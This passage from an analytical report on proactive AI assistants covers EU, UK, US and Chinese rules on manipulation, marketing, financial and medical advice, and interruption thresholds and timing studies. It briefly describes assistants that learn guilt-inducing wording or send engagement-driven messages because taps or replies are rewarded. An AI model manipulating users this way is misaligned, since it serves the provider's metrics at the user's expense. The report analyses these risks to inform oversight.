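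A provider is not exempt just because nobody designed the manipulation. An effect on behaviour is enough to meet the second condition, and the European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended. The assistant that learned to make Ines feel guilty is therefore not automatically exempt.

Harm is much harder to show. If the assistant steers Ines to running shoes that cost €15 too much, she has plainly not suffered significant harm. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate, and a similar loss every week would cost her €780 a year, which might be significant if she were poor. If 2,000 of the assistant's 20,000 users each lost €15 once, the total would be €30,000, but it would be hard to argue that any of them had suffered significant harm. Exploiting Ines's tiredness would fall outside the ban on exploiting vulnerability,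 because the ban covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Heavy debt could well count as an economic situation.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Ines knows, because she installed the assistant, but a client who gets an email from it may not. The article does not require an agent to explain why it wrote or who profits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone the rules on high-risk systems and the requirement for existing products to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. The proposal did not postpone the duty to disclose that a system is AI, and it left the two manipulation bans in force.

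Article 50 also requires anyone who deploys a system that infers emotions from biometric data, such as pulse readings from a watch, to tell the people exposed to it. The preamble counts sadness, anger and excitement as emotions, but treats pain and fatigue as physical states. The provider therefore probably has to tell Ines if the assistant uses her pulse to guess that she is upset, but probably not if it only guesses that she is tired, at least under the AI Act.

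The GDPR still covers the watch data in both cases. It gives Ines the right to see the personal data the provider holds about her, which can include inferences, and to stop its use for direct marketing without giving a reason. She has less power over which messages the agent chooses to send. The GDPR's limits on purely automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a suggestion to go to bed early has no such effect.

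Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), the regulator says that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools. They have now promised not to, and the regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It is also concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent. Ines's client, for example, probably doesn't know that her assistant reads his emails.

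The statement covers only model training. It doesn't address whether an assistant may use the client's email to decide what to suggest to Ines, which is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. Using the email to warn her of a clash in her calendar is easy to defend, but using a friend's email about a divorce to choose when to suggest a holiday would be much harder to justify.

EU consumer law resembles Britain's, which grew out of it. Both apply a test of whether a practice affects a transactional decision, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets this broadly enough to include a decision to keep using a service or to keep scrolling. Under that interpretation, luring people back to an app could be an unfair practice even if nothing is for sale, although the guidance does not bind the courts.

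The planned Digital Fairness Act could settle the point. In 2025 the Commission consulted on it, covering addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would then need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Act is therefore not yet binding, and a provider's claim to comply with it means very little.

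### The United States and China

In the United States, state law is fairly specific about companion chatbots but much less so about assistants. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices by almost any company, but no federal statute specifically covers personal agents. Senator Warner's office (2026) has circulated a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would.

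*Designing Loyalty* (2026), an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also proposes a duty of loyalty. Its claim that no rule currently requires developers to disclose their conflicts of interest is too sweeping, at least for Britain, where the CMA expects comparison services to disclose their links with suppliers. But the brief is right that an agent can favour its provider without anyone paying for a particular recommendation, for example by suggesting the provider's own calendar or payment service. Disclosure rules for advertising fit that case badly.

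California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement, but legislators removed this requirement. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

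New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, is unusual because its definition of an "AI companion" mentions unprompted contact. The law defines the term as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator must have a procedure for handling signs of suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. Unprompted questions therefore help to bring a product under the law, but the law does not restrict them.

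A general assistant could easily meet this definition. If the invented assistant remembered Ines's divorce, asked one evening how she was feeling about it and discussed it with her for an hour, it would do all three things. New York exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, which might protect the provider for a while. But that exemption becomes less convincing if the provider starts advertising the assistant as a friend who is always there, so an overseer needs to review the marketing as well as the software.

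Washington's HB 2225 comes closest to regulating the messages themselves. From 1 January 2027, it will ban companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors. These include prompting a young user to return for emotional support or companionship, praising them excessively to prolong use, and simulating loneliness or guilt when they want to leave. The law could therefore cover both "I miss you" and the gentler "come back and talk", but only when a companion chatbot sends them to a minor.

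Two other state laws address when apps may notify children. California's SB 976 restricts notifications from services with "addictive feeds" between midnight and 6 a.m., and during school hours on weekdays from September to May, unless a parent agrees. A federal court blocked these limits in December 2024, in a suit by the trade group NetChoice. An appeal ruling in September 2025 let most of the rest of the law stand but did not revive the notification limits. New York's SAFE for Kids Act also restricts notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She proposed draft rules in September 2025.

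Even if fully in force, these laws would probably not cover a personal agent. They target feeds that rank material made or shared by users, and an agent writes its own messages. They could therefore block a 2 a.m. notification to a teenager about a classmate's video but allow a suggestion from an assistant. Adults have even less protection. Federal telemarketing rules bar sales calls before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. Courts disagree about how far such rules cover texts, but a text suggesting an early night would not be a sales call anyway.

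China has addressed dependence more directly. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final Interim Measures took effect in July 2026. The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human company design goals. Providers would have had to look for signs of dependence and step in when these became serious, remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The rules apply to services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally, so they probably do not cover a plain calendar assistant. They also reduce privacy, because providers have to monitor users' moods to detect dependence.

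### When a suggestion becomes marketing, financial advice or a medical device

Some messages are subject to additional rules because of what they suggest. An agent that can write about anything may send such a message without its provider noticing.

The rules on direct marketing are the easiest to break. British law defines direct marketing as the communication, by any means, of advertising or marketing material directed at particular individuals. "Your subscription renews on Friday" is a service message. If the assistant adds "upgrade today and save 20%", the message becomes marketing, even if the product is the provider's own and nobody else has paid for the mention.

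Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations generally require consent for marketing by email or text. Companies may write to existing customers without consent about their own similar products if they offer an easy way to refuse, but this exception does not cover a partner's products. The law is less clear about promotions inside an assistant's own app. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that adverts displayed among the messages in an email inbox count as direct marketing by electronic mail. By analogy, a paid suggestion among an assistant's ordinary messages might count too, so a careful provider would ask for consent in every channel.

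In financial services, the FCA looks at what a product does. The News International reports that the FCA has warned that calling a company a technology provider does not exempt it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to social media platforms and technology providers as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice, financial promotions, credit broking and payment services among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA concedes that the boundary is difficult to draw where a language model relies on personalised context, which an assistant with a long memory would have.

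Suppose an assistant notices that a user has had £10,000 in her current account for three months. It may tell her so and add, in general terms, that savings accounts usually pay more. If it advises her to put £5,000 into a particular investment fund, it is probably giving regulated advice. If the provider earns something when she invests, the message may also be a financial promotion, which an authorised firm generally has to make or approve.

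Britain's rules on financial promotions distinguish solicited from unsolicited approaches, and allow fewer exemptions for unsolicited approaches made in an interactive dialogue. The drafters were thinking of telephone and doorstep salesmen, but an AI assistant that starts a chat about a fund without being asked could also fit the description.

The line between advice and guidance may move. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, considered how AI will change retail finance. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the review found the existing framework a strong foundation but expected increasing pressure on that line. *Does agentic AI count as regulated advice*, by the compliance software company Aveni, says the review describes a category of "advice-like support", which is highly personalised and resembles regulated advice but falls outside the current rules. Widening the definition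 of regulated advice would protect more people, but it could also leave people who cannot afford an adviser without cheap help. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It has announced a policy sprint on agents, a short joint project with firms and policymakers. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator has also outlined good and poor practice and wants agents to have clear limits.

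The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their financial information and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because a recommendation to buy a named fund is still a recommendation even with "this is not financial advice" written under it.

In Britain and the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or monitoring a disease. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device, and American law similarly exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. "You've been sleeping less this week" therefore counts as lifestyle advice. "Your breathing at night suggests sleep apnoea" looks like diagnosis, and "take half your usual dose tonight" looks like treatment.

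This test is weak because it depends on what the provider "intends". Regulators judge intention mainly from labels, instructions and advertising, and a general assistant's advertising may cover only groceries and travel. The assistant may still write the sentence about sleep apnoea, because nobody listed its possible messages in advance. A provider that wants to stay outside the medical rules should test whether its agent writes such messages and, if it does, stop it. If the provider finds them and lets them continue, it will be much harder to deny the intention.

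### The four messages under these rules

The table applies British and EU law to the four messages from the previous section, on the assumption that Ines is an adult.

| Message | What the law clearly requires | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claim reminder | A true deadline, and a lawful basis for reading the emails | Whether and when to remind her |
| Bedtime suggestion | A lawful basis for using sleep data, probably her explicit consent | Whether to advise her, how often and in what tone |
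| Partner's shoes | A clear label, truthful claims and a way to refuse marketing, with prior consent for email or text | Whether to mention the cheaper shop |
| "I miss you" | Probably a way to refuse, if it counts as marketing | Almost everything else |

The claim reminder is lawful, even if Ines accepts the offer to open the form. But in Britain, helping a policyholder complete a claim and then negotiating the settlement can be a regulated insurance activity when a company does it as a business. Muse's users already report that it negotiates their bills. A provider that wants its assistant to negotiate insurance claims too should take legal advice first.

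Data about sleep can reveal something about a person's health, so the provider should treat it as health data and ask for explicit consent. Once Ines has agreed that the assistant may use her watch data for suggestions about sleep, no rule clearly covers the bedtime suggestion itself or limits how often the assistant can send it. She could withdraw her consent at any time, but she might then lose the sleep reports she values. Many general consents given at sign-up are not specific enough to cover these messages, but where one is, the "ask first" verdict in the previous section is stricter than the law.

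The law is strictest about the shoe offer. The provider has to make clear that the message is an advertisement, and to stop such messages when Ines objects. If it times the message for the evening after a bad night because tired people buy more, it is using her sleep data for a new purpose, which consent to sleep advice would not cover. A fully labelled offer at €120 would probably still be legal even though another shop charges €105. The provider has to disclose how much of the market the assistant searched only if the assistant presents itself as comparing prices, and a message that openly promotes one partner's discount does not do that. Requiring the provider to mention the cheaper pair would take something like the duty of loyalty that Stanford HAI and Warner's office propose.

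No rule clearly forbids an AI assistant from telling an adult "I miss you." One such message causes no significant harm, so Article 5 of the AI Act does not apply, and Ines already knows that the sender is software. Under the Commission's broad reading of EU consumer law, the message might unfairly influence a decision to keep using the service, but someone would have to win that argument in court. The rules against junk mail are the most promising. A message that tries to bring a customer back to a service promotes that service, so it is arguably direct marketing. If it is, Ines could insist that it stop.

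American law would not help her much either. New York's definition of a companion refers to unprompted questions, so "I miss you" fits it poorly because it is a statement. "Are you lonely tonight?" would fit better, but even then only the duties about disclosure and suicide would apply.

The law also has few rules for an agent that should have spoken but did not. Britain's Consumer Duty requires regulated financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers, but the provider of a general assistant usually has no such duty when the assistant lets Ines pay a forged invoice without warning her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as the €1,500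 on the invoice. Ines would have her best claim if the provider had advertised the assistant as able to catch fraud, because consumer law holds the provider to that description.

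## Deciding when the agent may interrupt

The law lets the provider make most decisions about when the agent gives advice. If the provider's only rule is something like "message the user when it would help", an overseer can't check whether the agent follows it, because the provider could defend almost any message as helpful. A rule is easier to check if it states when the agent decides whether to send a message, which facts the agent may use, and how likely the user must be to want the message.

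### The parts of a rule

Health researchers have written such rules for years. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani et al., 2018) divides a JITAI into six parts. Two are the decision points and decision rules mentioned earlier. The intervention options are everything the system could do at a decision point, including doing nothing, and the tailoring variables are the facts about a person that the choice depends on. The proximal outcome is the effect designers look for soon after a message, and the distal outcome is the long-term result they want.

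The table fills in these parts for a stop-smoking programme, an example from *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, and for the invented assistant.

| Part | Stop-smoking programme | Ines's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | Fewer missed appointments, deadlines and bills after three months |
| Proximal outcome | Using a self-control strategy within the past hour | Ines settles the clash or deadline by the next evening |
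| Decision points | Every two hours while the person is awake | Five reviews a day |
| Tailoring variables | Stress, as the person reports it | The deadline, what missing it would cost, whether Ines is busy, whether she has already dealt with it |
| Options | Suggest an easy strategy, suggest a harder one, or send nothing | Send a full message, ask a one-line question, wait, or send nothing |
| Decision rule | Connects the reported stress to one of the three options | Compares the chance that Ines wants the message with a threshold |

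The proximal outcome deserves the most attention because a system that learns will learn to improve whatever its designers measure. If the provider counts a tap on the message as success, the assistant may learn the guilt-inducing wording described earlier. A better measure is whether she settled the clash, which her calendar shows. But she might have settled it without help, and only an experiment can show whether the assistant made the difference.

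Five reviews a day are enough for calendar clashes, which can usually wait a few hours, but they would miss a forged invoice that arrives at 11.05 and that Ines pays at 11.15. To catch fraud, the assistant needs an extra decision point when she opens a payment.

*Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), found that 55% used only self-reported data for tailoring, while 13 of the studies used only passive monitoring. A personal agent relies far more on inference from mail, calendars and sensors, so its provider has more to explain. Even among the JITAIs, 44% of the reports did not specify how they processed their data. Without that information, an overseer may know that an assistant uses "watch data" but not which pulse reading the software treats as stress.

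### When a message is worth the interruption

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Horvitz explained how a program can choose between acting and staying silent when it is uncertain what the user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to schedule a meeting. After training on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted help with a new one.

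There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either offers it or doesn't. Call the chance that she wants help p. The gain is how much better off she is with a wanted message than without it. The cost is how much worse off she is with an unwanted message than with silence. On average, speaking is better than silence when

p × gain > (1 − p) × cost

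and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > cost / (cost + gain)

Suppose an unwanted message wastes 2 minutes of Ines's time, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing, and a wanted one saves her 6 minutes. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. At that threshold, one message in four saves her 6 minutes and the other three waste 2 minutes each, so she breaks even.

Horvitz shows how the threshold changes with the situation. It rises when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted interruption does more harm then. If she is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse, so the threshold falls. The table gives invented figures.

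| Situation | Cost of an unwanted message (minutes) | Gain from a wanted message (minutes) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine message at a quiet moment | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| The same message while Ines is concentrating | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| The same message when the last free slots are going | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Warning about a forged invoice | 2 | 1,500 | 0.13% |
| Routine message, with 1.5 minutes of value to the provider added | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6% |

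In the earlier forged-invoice example, a correct warning saves €750 on average, which is worth 25 hours to someone who values her time at €30 an hour. But a threshold of 0.13% would allow about 750 warnings for each correct one, and Ines would have stopped reading them long before the correct one arrived. The formula treats each message in isolation, so a sensible threshold for fraud must be much higher, perhaps 5%.

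The last row shows how the provider's interests can affect the rule. Suppose the provider counts every message, wanted or not, as worth 1.5 minutes to itself because messages bring people back to the app. The apparent loss from an unwanted message falls from 2 minutes to 0.5, and the apparent gain from a wanted one rises from 6 to 7.5, so the threshold drops to 0.5 / 8, or about 6%. At that threshold, one message in sixteen is wanted. Sixteen messages save Ines 6 minutes and waste 30, so she loses 24 minutes, the same amount the provider believes it has gained. If the provider valued each message at 2 minutes or more, the threshold would be zero and the assistant would send every message.

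Training that rewards the agent whenever a user replies could have the same effect as writing "1.5 minutes" into the software. An overseer can use the agent's behaviour to work out how much the provider is adding for itself. If the assistant sends routine suggestions when it puts the chance that Ines wants them at 10%, then on the stated figures the provider is adding 1.2 minutes per message (2 − 0.10 × 8). The provider might answer that an interruption takes only 40 seconds of her time, which would also give a threshold of 10%. That answer is fair if the provider wrote the figure down beforehand and has evidence for it.

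These minutes are guesses. If the loss could be anywhere from 1 to 4 minutes and the gain from 3 to 12, the threshold could be anywhere from 8% to 57%. The formula therefore can't prove that 25% is right, but to use it, the provider has to commit to an estimate of the loss its interruptions cause. Horvitz's LookOut got around the guesswork by letting users set the thresholds themselves.

Each kind of message needs its own threshold for interrupting. Tang and colleagues show that a fixed cut-off on the chance that the user needs help is not generally the best rule, because two messages can be equally likely to meet a need and still differ in quality or risk. The provider should define the kinds of message in advance. Otherwise it could label a shop's offer "urgent" to get a lower threshold.

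Horvitz adds a third option, asking Ines whether she wants help. A one-line question wastes less of her time than a full message if she wants nothing, but it helps her less if she does want help, because she has to answer and wait. Suppose an unwanted question takes half a minute of her time and a wanted one saves her 4 minutes. The assistant should then ask if the probability that she wants help is between 11% (0.5 / 4.5) and 43%, stay silent below that range, and send a full message above it. Tang and colleagues add that a question has no value as a source of information if no answer would change what the agent does next. For example, "Did you see the client's email?" has no such value if the assistant would propose a new time either way.

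### How often the user wants help

An assistant can have a sensible threshold and still waste its user's time, because most of the time she wants nothing from it. Suppose Ines wants help at 10% of the five daily decision points, or about once every two days. The assistant recognises 80% of those occasions, and it also sends a message at 20% of the points where she wants nothing. Leaving one-line questions aside, this gives:

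- useful messages: 5 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.4 a day
- useless messages: 5 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.9 a day
- net gain: 0.4 × 6 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.6 minutes a day

The assistant is right 80% of the time, both when she wants help and when she doesn't, but 69% of its messages are useless. If she wanted help at only 5% of the decision points, she would lose 0.7 minutes a day by using the same assistant.

An assistant can become more useful by missing more of the occasions when it could help. If a stricter rule caught only half of them but cut false alarms from 20% to 5%, the net gain would rise from 0.6 to 1.05 minutes a day. When a provider advertises how many needs its agent detects, an overseer therefore also has to know the agent's false alarm rate.

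A small average gain can also hide a large loss on one kind of message. The 20,000 users would get 26,000 messages a day, 8,000 of them useful, for a total gain of 200 hours. Suppose 10,000 of the messages concern the calendar, and 6,500 of those are useful. The other 16,000 are tips on sleep, shopping and exercise, of which 1,500 are useful. The calendar messages save about 533 hours a day and the tips waste about 333. Without the tips, the assistant would save its users more than twice as much time.

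The more often an agent checks whether to interrupt, the harder it is to control false alarms. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a desktop assistant that by default checks every 15 seconds whether to offer help. Over an eight-hour day that makes 1,920 decisions, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 19 useless messages.

### Whether the user can take the message in

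Ines may want help but be unable to use it, for instance while she is driving. JITAI researchers therefore distinguish need from receptivity, which is how able and willing a person is to take in and use a message at a given moment. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* describes need in terms of vulnerability, when a person is susceptible to a bad outcome, and opportunity, when a change for the better is possible. A gambler who has just lost a month's rent is vulnerable but may be unwilling to read advice.

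An agent can ask whether a suggestion would be welcome before making one. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* reports a two-week test of a chat agent with older adults affected by cognitive decline. The agent first asked a question to find out whether the person needed encouragement. If so, it asked whether they felt able and willing to do an activity later that day. It suggested one, such as a 30-minute walk, only if they did, and in the evening it asked whether they had done it. Asking first makes an unwanted suggestion unlikely, and it suits a programme with a single goal. For a general assistant, three questions for every suggestion would be worse than the interruptions they prevent.

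The other way is to infer receptivity from data. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra et al., 2021) tested this with a phone app that encouraged 83 people to walk more. For each message, the app chose at random whether to send it at a moment that a model predicted would be good or at a random time. The models raised receptivity by up to 40%. But the study measured receptivity by whether people responded to the message, and people may respond just to clear a notification. An overseer should not accept a high response rate as proof that the messages came at good moments.

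An assistant can sometimes infer when to interrupt without using sensitive data. LookOut measured how long people spent reading an email before they turned to the calendar. They took longer over longer emails, up to a point, so the program waited longer before offering help with those. An assistant that holds its messages until Ines has finished typing, or until a meeting in her calendar has ended, will avoid many badly timed interruptions without using her pulse to guess her mood.

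LookOut also withdrew its offers if the user didn't respond. Its animated character waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut had calculated a higher probability that she wanted help. Few messages from an assistant need to stay on the screen once they stop being useful. If Ines moves her physiotherapy appointment herself, the message about the clash should disappear.

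### A rule for Ines's assistant

With the figures above, a workable rule for each decision point could read as follows:

1. Stay silent about anything that Ines has not authorised the assistant to use or raise.
2. If she is about to suffer a serious loss, such as paying a forged invoice, warn her at once if the chance that the warning is correct is at least 5%.
3. If she is driving, hold everything else. If she is in a meeting, hold it until the next decision point, unless it would be useless by then and the chance that she wants it is at least 50%.
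4. Otherwise, send a full message if the chance that she wants it is at least 43%, ask a one-line question if it is between 11% and 43%, and stay silent below that.
5. Record the decision, the estimated chance and the facts behind it, even when the decision is to stay silent.

For the clash with physiotherapy, the third line makes the assistant wait at 11.00, while Ines is in her meeting. At 14.00 she still hasn't replied to the client or changed the appointment, so the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she wants help and sends the full message. If she had rearranged the appointment at 13.00, the estimate would have dropped to almost zero and the assistant would have stayed silent.

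Estimating these chances may require a language model, but ordinary software can apply the thresholds. An overseer can then read the thresholds and test what happens when they change. If the model makes the whole decision in one step, it may give a reason afterwards, but nobody can be sure that the reason determined the outcome.

### How well current systems time their help

Most experiments on timing concern work on a computer, where software can track what the user is doing. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a programming assistant that offered suggestions after the user had been idle for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds. It also offered help immediately when a program produced an error. Sixty-five students each spent 20 minutes with a version of this assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot. They completed 12–18% more tasks with the proactive assistant.

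One version waited only 5 seconds between suggestions, showed five at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the guiding instructions. It also raised productivity, but the share of participants who preferred it to the chatbot was only half as large as for the other versions. So an agent can annoy people even while helping them get more done, and a provider that measures only output won't notice the annoyance. We can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from the assistant speaking first, because it could read the user's code and the ordinary chatbot could not.

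Physical tasks are harder. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, including Horvitz, 2026) tested whether five AI models could tell when a person had finished one step of a task, such as assembling a badge, and was ready for the next instruction. The test used recordings of 1,179 steps, which lasted from 3 seconds to almost 8 minutes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro struck the best balance between saving time and avoiding premature instructions. It gave the next instruction too early in 11.0% of the steps, or about once in a ten-step task, and saved 31.9% of the time that perfect timing would have saved.

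Gemini reached this result by choosing when to check. It estimated how long a step would take, checked when that time was up, and either moved on or set a new wait. When the researchers had the same model check every second, with much the same information, it saved more time (44.9%) but spoke too early in 35.7% of the steps. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

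The same study shows how a standard accuracy score can mislead. The version of Gemini that watched video was the most accurate at answering "is the step finished?", with 82.6% correct, but it spoke too early in 47.9% of the steps, because one wrong "yes" is enough to interrupt somebody, however many correct answers surround it. Very few of the systems beat a simple timer that used no AI and waited as long as an expert had taken plus a fixed number of seconds. With ten extra seconds, the timer went off too early in 18.7% of the steps and saved 23.6% of the possible time. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better, but a provider should still have to show that its model beats a simple timer.

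An agent could also learn its timing from each user. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches a person's screen and adjusts when it offers help according to their reactions. Ten people used it for a week. The researchers measured its timing with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of offers that people welcomed with the share of needs that the assistant caught. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people got no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six began to receive some after Coco adapted.

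This is encouraging, but the study covered only ten people and one week, and nobody used a version of Coco that didn't learn. The score also included a missed need only when someone asked Coco for help after it had stayed silent, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge probably misses some needs.

Shao and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, in which an AI model played four kinds of user. Its results show a problem with the F1 score, which doesn't count the times an assistant correctly stays silent. With one of the models they tried, learning raised the score from 0.19 to 0.48 but also raised the false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 24.9%, an increase they call slight. If the two versions performed the same way for Ines, who wants help at one decision point in ten, the untrained one would save her 0.1 minutes a day, while the trained one would waste almost 0.8 minutes despite its much higher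 score.

The average also hides differences between users. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for the simulated user who was eager to work hands-on with the assistant, but stayed at 0.39 for the one who wanted to learn and welcomed help only when stuck. An overseer should ask for results for the users who want the least help, since an agent that speaks too often would harm them most.

Another design gives the decision to a separate, much smaller program. Liu and colleagues trained one that tracks which files, apps and web pages a person uses, and runs the language model only when help seems worthwhile. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event. The program also picks out the files and pages most relevant to the suggestion. Together, these two functions raised the F1 scores of all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points out of 100 on average. When the researchers removed the decision about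 when to speak and let the models make a suggestion at every event, the scores fell by only 3.2 points on average.

That small difference probably reflects the data more than the value of silence. Most events in the program's training data count as deserving help, whereas in ordinary life most do not. The program also speaks whenever its score reaches 0.5. Under Horvitz's formula, that would be right only if a useless message did as much harm as a useful one did good and the score were a true probability. The score probably isn't a true probability, because the training gave less weight to the common cases in which help was wanted. The design still helps with oversight, because the provider can log one number for every event and replace the language model without changing the rule for when to speak.

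Oh and colleagues use simulated projects to test whether an agent puts urgent work first and postpones work that competes with it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% on this, and every other model scored below 20%. Moving Opus 5 from one agent program to another raised its timing score by 21.1%, so a provider can't rely on a model's published score and has to test the product it sells. The test concerns scheduling more than conversation, so a high score would not show that an agent leaves people alone when it should.

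Their survey of 30 people measured the preference for waiting described earlier. Acceptance rose from 26.7% for help that competed with a task in progress to 97.8% for help prepared during an inactive period. Even when reviewing the work would take just ten minutes and nothing else was urgent, 64.4% preferred to have it later. An assistant that is unsure should therefore wait before sending most routine messages.

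Language models may be quite good at choosing health messages. In *The Last JITAI?*, Haag and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to decide on and write prompts for physical activity in cardiac rehabilitation. They invented three patients, put each in five situations, and collected 450 decisions and messages. GPT-4's suggestions received better ratings than those of ten laypeople and ten health professionals, including for how appropriate and effective they seemed. But no patient received the messages, so the study cannot show that anyone would have welcomed them.

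### Checking the silences

The longest of these tests with real users lasted a week. None covered months of ordinary life in which an agent might bring up a person's health, money or family, and none involved a provider that stood to gain from the agent's messages. The tests also provide little evidence about cases where an agent should have spoken but didn't.

That last gap affects an agent in daily use too. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent sees when a user rejects a poor suggestion but never finds out whether she needed help when it stayed silent. If it learns only from the reactions it can see, it will learn to favor moments when people readily accept suggestions, and it may neglect people who would have benefited at other times. Coco tries to solve this by searching its records for signs of a missed need, such as somebody repeating the same operation or getting stuck. But a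 person who is stuck may be enjoying the puzzle, so these signs are better used as a reason to ask than as proof that the agent was wrong to stay silent.

A provider can estimate how often its assistant fails to offer wanted help by asking users about a random sample of the times it stayed silent. The invented assistant stays silent at 74,000 of its 100,000 daily decision points, and on the figures above, somebody wanted help at 2,000 of those. If the provider picks 1,000 of the silences and asks those users in the evening, "Would a message about your calendar have helped at eleven today?", about 27 should say yes. The provider could then conclude that the true number of misses that day is probably between 1,300 and 2,700. Even if it did this every day, each user would get a question only about once every three weeks. The question has to name the subject, because few people can say whether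 an unspecified message would have helped them.

The messages that the assistant does send need a similar check. The provider should group them by the assistant's estimate of the chance that the user wanted them, and ask a sample of users whether each message was worth the interruption. Users should have wanted roughly 45% of the messages that the assistant rated between 40% and 50%. If the true share is 15%, the assistant is sending full messages where the rule allows only a question, even though it followed the rule every time according to the record.

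## Setting limits on memory, topics and frequency

The rule for Ines's assistant relies on the assistant's own estimate of whether she wants a message. Asking a sample of users can show that these estimates are wrong, but only after people have received the messages. An overseer can also set limits that apply regardless of the assistant's estimate. These limits are crude, and each will block some messages that users would have welcomed. But ordinary software can enforce most of them, and an outsider can check that it does.

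### Storing, inferring and starting a conversation

A single switch for "memory" combines three decisions: what the assistant may store, what it may infer, and what it may use to start a conversation. Ines should be able to make each decision separately. She wants the assistant to store the pulse and movement readings from her watch because she looks at her sleep chart on Sundays. Software could guess from the same readings that she slept badly, that she had been drinking or that she is pregnant, since the resting pulse rises in pregnancy. She may want only the first guess. Even if she is glad to see on Sunday that she slept badly, she may not want the assistant to bring it up on Wednesday, an hour before a presentation.

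| Permission | What the assistant can do with it | What Ines loses by refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Keep the nightly readings | Her sleep chart |
| Infer | Conclude that she slept badly three nights running | An answer to "why am I so tired this week?" |
| Start a conversation | Bring up her sleep unasked | Advice she did not think to ask for |

The third permission has to cover the timing and wording of messages as well as their subject. An assistant that never mentions sleep could still send its shoe offers after bad nights, and Ines would see only the offer, not the reason for its timing. If she refuses this permission, the software that chooses messages should not receive her sleep data at all. A reasonable exception is to let data hold back a message that it isn't allowed to prompt. If the watch shows that she is asleep, the assistant can wait until she wakes.

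A note such as "sleeps badly" can remain after the readings it came from are deleted. The provider therefore needs to record which data each inference rests on and delete them together. In ChatGPT, according to the website longform.social, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes unwanted references less frequent but leaves the information in place. To remove it, the user has to delete it from every chat, file, summary and connected app that holds it. Making references less frequent is not enough for unprompted messages. The agent should never again raise a subject the user has refused, which requires a filter outside the language model.

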